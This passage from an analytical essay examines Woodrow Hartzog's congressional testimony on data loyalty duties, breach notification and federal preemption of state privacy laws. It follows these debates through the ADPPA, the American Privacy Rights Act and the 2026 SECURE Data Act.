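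A company whose revenue depends on surveillance would still have good reason to read its duty as narrowly as possible, and enforcers would have to overcome that incentive every time. The fear of complacency applies less to Hartzog than to someone who proposes fiduciary duties alone, because he also asked for bans and collection limits. But Khan and Pozen have a point about how far a duty of loyalty reaches. Richards and colleagues concede that their own version, which protects people who entrust data to a company, would need more rules for data brokers and advertising networks that have no direct relationship with the people they track.

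### Is "best interests" too vague?

Critics also ask what loyalty would require. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Richards and Hartzog concluded that it should mean making decisions in users' best interests rather than obeying them. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *Legislating Data Loyalty*, paired this general duty with specific rules for the situations that most tempt companies to serve themselves. Lawyers similarly owe their clients general loyalty, and a separate rule forbids them to mix a client's money with the firm's.

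The specific rules cover five areas:

| Area | What the company does | A rule that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers and keeps data | Collect only what is necessary |
| Personalisation | Treats people differently based on their data | No wrongful discrimination |
| Gatekeeping | Lets others reach people or their data | Bind recipients by contract |
| Influencing | Steers people's behaviour | No abusive design |
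| Mediation | Arranges how users interact | Safeguards against harassment |

The 2023 model statute narrows the general duty further. It bases the duty on the interests of reasonable users, so a company need not discover each person's private wishes. It also limits the duty to what people have exposed to the company. For example, Google would have no obligation to remind Android users to brush their teeth, although a dental health app might have one.

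This makes the duty clearer, but applying it still takes a good deal of judgment. Under the model statute, a practice conflicts with users' best interests when the company's benefits are disproportionate to the users' risks. The essay quotes this clause twice, once with "disproportionate" and once with "significantly disproportionate". The difference would matter a great deal to companies, because the second version would cover fewer practices. Neither version includes a way to weigh advertising profit against the risk of manipulation.

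The rules on advertising are much firmer. At the hearing, Rothenberg said sending dog food advertisements to dog owners was harmless and even helpful. The model statute would allow such an advertisement on a website about dogs but ban advertising based on tracking people's behaviour across sites and services.

### The cost to small firms

Todd Young of Indiana worried that strict privacy rules would protect the largest companies from competition. He cited an economics working paper that appeared to show that investment in start-ups fell significantly after the GDPR, while large incumbents gained market share. He asked how Congress could avoid the same result.

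Leibowitz suggested that truly small businesses might need an exemption or lighter rules. Dodge preferred to look at the kind and amount of data a business handles as well as its size. Hartzog replied that small businesses can also cause significant privacy harm, and that what is good for part of the economy may not be good for society. He accepted that Congress could craft exemptions, on the condition that a business that will not accept "the cost of admission" does not get to collect the data.

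His condition makes sense for a five-person company that holds a million people's location records. But it does not address Young's point about competition, because a large company can spread the same compliance costs over far more customers. Hartzog and Richards later argued that loyalty rules would help new companies, which could sell honest products without losing business to manipulative rivals. This prediction is plausible, but they gave no measurements to support it. Their 2023 model statute, which they say is not their ideal law, exempts small businesses altogether.

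### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

In 2022 a bipartisan federal bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, used "duty of loyalty" as the title of one of its major parts. Schatz had written to the bill's negotiators, urging them to include such a duty. The bill passed out of committee, but Congress did not enact it.

The text did less than the title suggested. As Hartzog and Richards pointed out, its central rule was data minimisation: a company could collect, process or transfer data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a requested service, or for another permitted purpose. In Hartzog's 2019 terms, this is closer to a data boundary than to loyalty. The rule would have dealt well with the flashlight app. But a video service, which needs some viewing history to recommend films, could follow the rule and still design its feed to keep a tired viewer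 awake. Hartzog and Richards wanted a general ban on acting against users' best interests, which the bill lacked.

They thought another proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, came closest to their idea. The version they discussed would have required platforms to act in the best interests of minors, though it called this a duty of care.

Federal law already imposes a narrower duty similar to loyalty on consumer finance companies. Its ban on abusive practices, which Hartzog and Richards recommended as a model, forbids these companies to take unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable belief that they are acting in her interests. The ban does not generally cover social networks or flashlight apps.

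The Data Care Act would go further, and its supporters have kept reintroducing it. The 2025 version still includes a duty of loyalty and bars companies from using contracts to waive people's rights, according to Congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 3570 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the bill as introduced on 18 December 2025 and, in September 2026, still showed it in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Hartzog had testified seven years earlier.

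## Why did he oppose overriding stronger state laws?

A federal privacy law can leave some people worse off if it replaces a strong state law with weaker rules. Hartzog warned of this at both hearings and asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed. He explained his reasons most fully in 2015, when he had twelve years of state breach laws to draw on.

### What a national breach law could take away

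The state laws differed in which data they covered, whom a company had to tell and how quickly. Some set deadlines of 5 to 30 days, while others required notice without unreasonable delay. In his prepared statement, Hartzog counted 17 states that let individuals sue, though his footnote lists 16 states and the District of Columbia. A federal law that overrode stronger state laws, set a 30-day deadline and allowed no private suits would have taken rights away from people in those places, even if it helped residents of the three states with no breach law.

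A federal law could also override state rules without protecting everything they covered. Hartzog's examples of such gaps were paper records, which thieves still target, and breaches that affect the residents of only one state. If a landlord lost a box of tenants' paper files, a federal law limited to digital records would not require him to tell the tenants. If that law had also displaced the state's breach law, perhaps no other law would require it.

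Hartzog did not want a single agency to take over data security either. Bobby Rush of Illinois told him somebody had to be in charge and asked whether one agency should have the final say. Hartzog said no, because good security varies by industry, and the Federal Communications Commission, for instance, knows satellite and cable companies better than a general regulator would. He said agencies with overlapping powers already coordinate their investigations or agree in writing who will handle which cases. States add staff and money and are closer to the people affected.

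He also thought it was too early to lock in the rules. Nobody had settled how to define personal information, how long a company should have to report a breach, or what a notice should look like. States could try different answers and revise them, but if federal law barred stronger state laws, Congress's first attempt would apply everywhere until Congress changed it.

Jennifer Barrett-Glasgow of Acxiom doubted that overriding state laws would cost consumers much protection. She said that a federal law requiring both security and notification would raise protection across the country, and that very few state provisions would protect consumers better. She had a good point about security, since only about twelve states had a general security requirement. But a federal minimum standard would have given people in the other states that protection without overriding any state's law.

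### Representative Kennedy's clause

Joseph Kennedy III of Massachusetts asked about the wording of preemption. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record, he read out a clause from some legislative proposals that would displace any state law, rule, regulation, requirement, standard or other provision with the force of law "relating to" the security of personal data or notification after a breach.

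The Massachusetts breach statute fits that description. It requires a company to notify the state's consumer affairs office and attorney general as well as the affected resident. The consumer affairs office could also issue data security regulations. Those regulations have the force of law, so the clause would cover them too. Hartzog agreed that it would cover them, along with other states' security requirements.

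Kennedy also asked about tort and contract law, much of which comes from court decisions. If a shop promises to encrypt customers' card numbers and doesn't, a customer might sue. A judge could decide that the legal rule behind her claim is a "provision having force and effect of law" relating to data security, and dismiss the case. Hartzog called the language very broad and said losing such claims would be a problem, because those based on companies' promises had been among the more successful. He had less hope for ordinary negligence claims, in which victims struggle to prove that a particular breach caused their loss.

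### When should a company have to tell people?

Hartzog worried about the proposals for a harm trigger for a similar reason. Elizabeth Hyman, speaking for the technology companies, wanted people to be notified only if someone had accessed their information and was likely to use it harmfully. Hartzog objected that harm is hard to define and even harder to predict. The Sony hackers had published employees' records online, which can hurt people without costing them money. Thieves can also combine stolen data with other data, or use it to write a convincing email that tricks the victim into revealing more.

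The default rule matters a great deal when nobody knows whether a breach will cause harm. Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has copied its customer file but finds no sign of fraud. Under a harm trigger, the company could stay silent because it has no evidence that harm is likely. Hartzog preferred a presumption of notice, perhaps with a safe harbor (an exception for a company that can show there is no reasonable risk). The company would then have to tell its customers unless it could show, for example, that strong encryption had made the file useless to the thief.

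The two sides disagreed less on this than they seemed to. Barrett-Glasgow asked for a harm-based trigger but also praised the wording of the House's 2009 bill, which started from a presumption of notice.

She also warned that people ignore notices when they receive too many, as she thought had happened with banks' privacy notices. Hartzog had already told Janice Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that the country was "a very long way" from that point, but he cited no evidence. His view is in tension with his later testimony that privacy notices overwhelm people. Breach notices differ because they do not ask for permission, and he valued them partly for their use to companies and state officials. Companies can learn which attacks to expect, and attorneys general in California and New York had used breach reports to study trends.

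President Obama's draft contained the kind of safe harbor Hartzog wanted, but Hartzog wrote in his answers that the draft would override too much state law, and he called its notice requirements thin. A company would not have to say when the breach occurred, and in some circumstances would not have to inform credit reporting databases. He wrote that companies already had obligations under existing law, so there was "no urgency to produce a weaker solution".

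### How his position moved

Hartzog was open to some preemption in 2015. He told Burgess that it could be useful on a very limited scale, and he suggested in his statement that if Congress had to preempt, it should displace only state rules on the same specific point, such as the deadline for notice. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, generally opposed preemption but would accept it for a strong enough standard. He asked whether Hartzog was categorically against it, and Hartzog said he was not, so long as the federal standard was "at or above what we currently have".

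This condition was hard to meet because 47 states had 47 different standards. To match the strongest state on every point, a federal law would need a deadline of about five days, allow private suits, and require notice of breaches that posed no proven risk. The industry witnesses told Welch they could support a strong standard in exchange for preemption, but they tied that standard to harm. Both sides could therefore endorse a "strong" federal law but mean different things by it.

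By 2019 Hartzog opposed preemption more firmly. Maria Cantwell asked the Senate panel whether Congress could pass meaningful privacy legislation without it. Leibowitz said no, and the other industry witnesses also wanted federal law to replace state law, though Rothenberg saw a role for the states in enforcement. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Hartzog replied that preemption was unnecessary and "could be actively harmful". He told Cantwell that the case for it assumed "we figured out exactly what all the rules should be".

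Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked whether California's law should be a floor for the federal one. The industry witnesses said it should, or at least that the federal law should be as strong. Their answer did not rule out preemption, because Congress could write a law stricter than California's and still forbid the states to go further. Hartzog called exceeding California "a start", but said that preemption also raised questions of nimbleness and ossification, meaning whether the rules could still change.

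That goes further than what he told Welch, since a federal law could meet the 2015 condition on the day it passed and be out of date ten years later. He had already warned in 2015 against making rules permanent, but the worry probably mattered more to him in 2019 because the subject was broader and the states had hardly begun to regulate it. In his Senate statement, he credited the states with pioneering breach notification and biometric privacy rules, and warned that a weak federal law could endanger data transfers from Europe.

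He added that preemption of privacy laws "is not the norm". One exception is the children's privacy law. Leibowitz told the senators that it preempts state rules but lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

### The argument for one national rule

Leibowitz argued that a patchwork of state laws confuses the people it should protect. He imagined someone driving from Biloxi, Mississippi, to Bellevue, Washington, and meeting different privacy rules in each state. This is not his best example, because state privacy and breach laws generally protect a state's residents wherever they are. In his written statement, he made the stronger argument that it is unfair for a customer from Mississippi to have less protection than one from Connecticut when both use the same wireless service. A federal floor that left stronger state laws in place would narrow that gap but not close it.

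He also compared privacy with aviation and car safety, which he said are not regulated state by state. The aviation comparison is fair, but the seat belt comparison is only half right, because federal rules make manufacturers install the belts while each state decides whether people must wear them.

Senator Wicker pressed Hartzog on Europe, which had decided that it needed a single regulation, the GDPR, to replace laws that varied between member states. Wicker called the earlier regime advisory, but the old European directive had required each country to pass a law meeting common standards. He asked whether Hartzog would have left the differences in place. Hartzog said that the European and American systems and cultures were entirely different and that Americans were used to a patchwork.

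This was one of his weaker answers. Tradition does not show that a patchwork works well, and Europe's move to a single rulebook suggests that uniform rules can still protect privacy strongly. He could have pointed out that the Europeans unified their rules only after decades of national laws, and that they adopted a strict standard.

As Leibowitz told the committee, California's legislators had overridden their own cities' privacy rules when they passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. That makes it hard for the state to oppose a federal override by arguing that local experiments are valuable. Still, the example shows only that a legislature may reasonably want one rule for some territory, not how large the territory should be or whether the rule should be weak.

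### Fifty laws and their cost

Hartzog thought companies could cope with differing state laws. In 2015 he compared the differences among state data breach laws to those between Fuji and Red Delicious apples. He said that businesses follow fifty different state laws all the time and have plenty of professional help available. In 2019 he told Senator Wicker that he taught his students to deal with such patchworks of laws.

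Lawyers can manage fifty laws, but they charge for it, as Hyman had pointed out on behalf of small firms. Hartzog's apple comparison also creates a difficulty for him. Companies can comply with all the state laws at modest cost if the laws are nearly the same, but then the states are not running many experiments for a federal law to interrupt. Laws that differ enough for Congress to learn from them also cost more to follow.

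Frank Pallone said that companies operating nationally often limit the expense of complying with different state laws by following the strictest one everywhere, which also benefits people in other states. However, this means that legislators in one large state may set the rules for people who cannot vote for them.

Neither Hyman's oral testimony nor Leibowitz's prepared statement included a dollar estimate of the cost. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours preemption, projected that fifty state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small firms. The projection assumed a law in every state, but fewer than half had passed one by June 2026. It also doesn't measure what preemption would save, because companies would still have to pay to comply with the federal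 law.

### What the states did next

When Hartzog testified in 2019, state legislatures were considering 94 privacy proposals, by Leibowitz's count. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws in force, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

Most of these laws are similar. They typically let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and they leave enforcement to the state. IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* refers to a "so-called consensus framework in the states" that lacks a private right of action. California is the main exception. Its privacy rules also cover employees and job applicants, according to the Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*.

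Most states copied a common model, so the record only partly supports Hartzog's argument about state experiments. But a few states went further. Maryland prohibits the sale of sensitive data, and California lets residents delete their data from all data brokers with a single request. A federal ceiling could cancel these rules.

The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 was an attempt at compromise, like the American Data Privacy and Protection Act two years earlier. Cantwell, who had been wary of preemption in 2019, wrote it with the House Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, in return for limits on data collection and a right for individuals to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled its planned vote in June 2024, and the bill went no further.

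### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans offered a different bargain in April 2026, when John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413. The subcommittee that had heard Hartzog in 2015 held a hearing on the bill on 3 June. Its chairman was Gus Bilirakis, who had complained about the patchwork of state laws as a member in 2015.

The bill would let people correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used to make decisions with legal effect. A company would need opt-in consent to process sensitive data. It would have to disclose what it collects and for what purposes, and collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for those purposes.

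According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*, the bill would apply to a business that handles the personal data of more than 200,000 people a year and has at least $25 million in revenue. It would also cover one that handles the data of 100,000 people and earns a quarter of its revenue from selling data.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it. A company accused of a violation would have at least 45 days to fix the problem. In *Comprehensive federal privacy bill SECURE Data Act introduced by House Republicans*, the law firm Clark Hill describes the process as slower and less rigid than under some state laws. The bill would also create a searchable federal registry of data brokers.

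Its preemption clause closely resembles the one Kennedy read out in 2015. It would bar states from maintaining or enforcing any law, rule, regulation, requirement or standard that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, calls this a ceiling in its analysis *The SECURE Data Act* and warns that the clause may override many claims over data breaches under state statutes and common law. Kennedy had raised the same concern eleven years earlier.

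Supporters say the bill would protect people who have no protection now. Bilirakis told the hearing that whether the law protects an American's data now "depends entirely on which state they're in". Residents of the 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law would gain new rights. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses were struggling with the differences between states, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* adds that more than 2,500 state lawmakers from both parties have supported the approach the bill builds on.

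Critics answer that the new rights are too weak to justify the preemption. Fitzgerald (2026), EPIC's deputy director, told the subcommittee that weak rules with broad preemption were worse than no federal privacy law. She objected that companies could keep collecting whatever they liked as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy. The flashlight app's developer, for instance, could list advertising as a purpose, but would still need the user's consent if location data counted as sensitive.

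Maryland's residents would probably lose more than most. Their state now bans companies from selling their sensitive data, even with their consent, while the federal bill might allow the sale if they opt in. Pallone also said that the clause would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, breach notification, civil rights and children's online safety. IAPP is more cautious. It expects the bill to displace state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and "possibly" some sector-specific laws. Courts would have to decide how closely a state law must relate to the Act before the Act overrides it.

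Even some Republicans had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted a "blatant opt-in" before companies could share people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted he often scrolls past policies and clicks yes.

The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no formal action after the bill's referral on 21 April.
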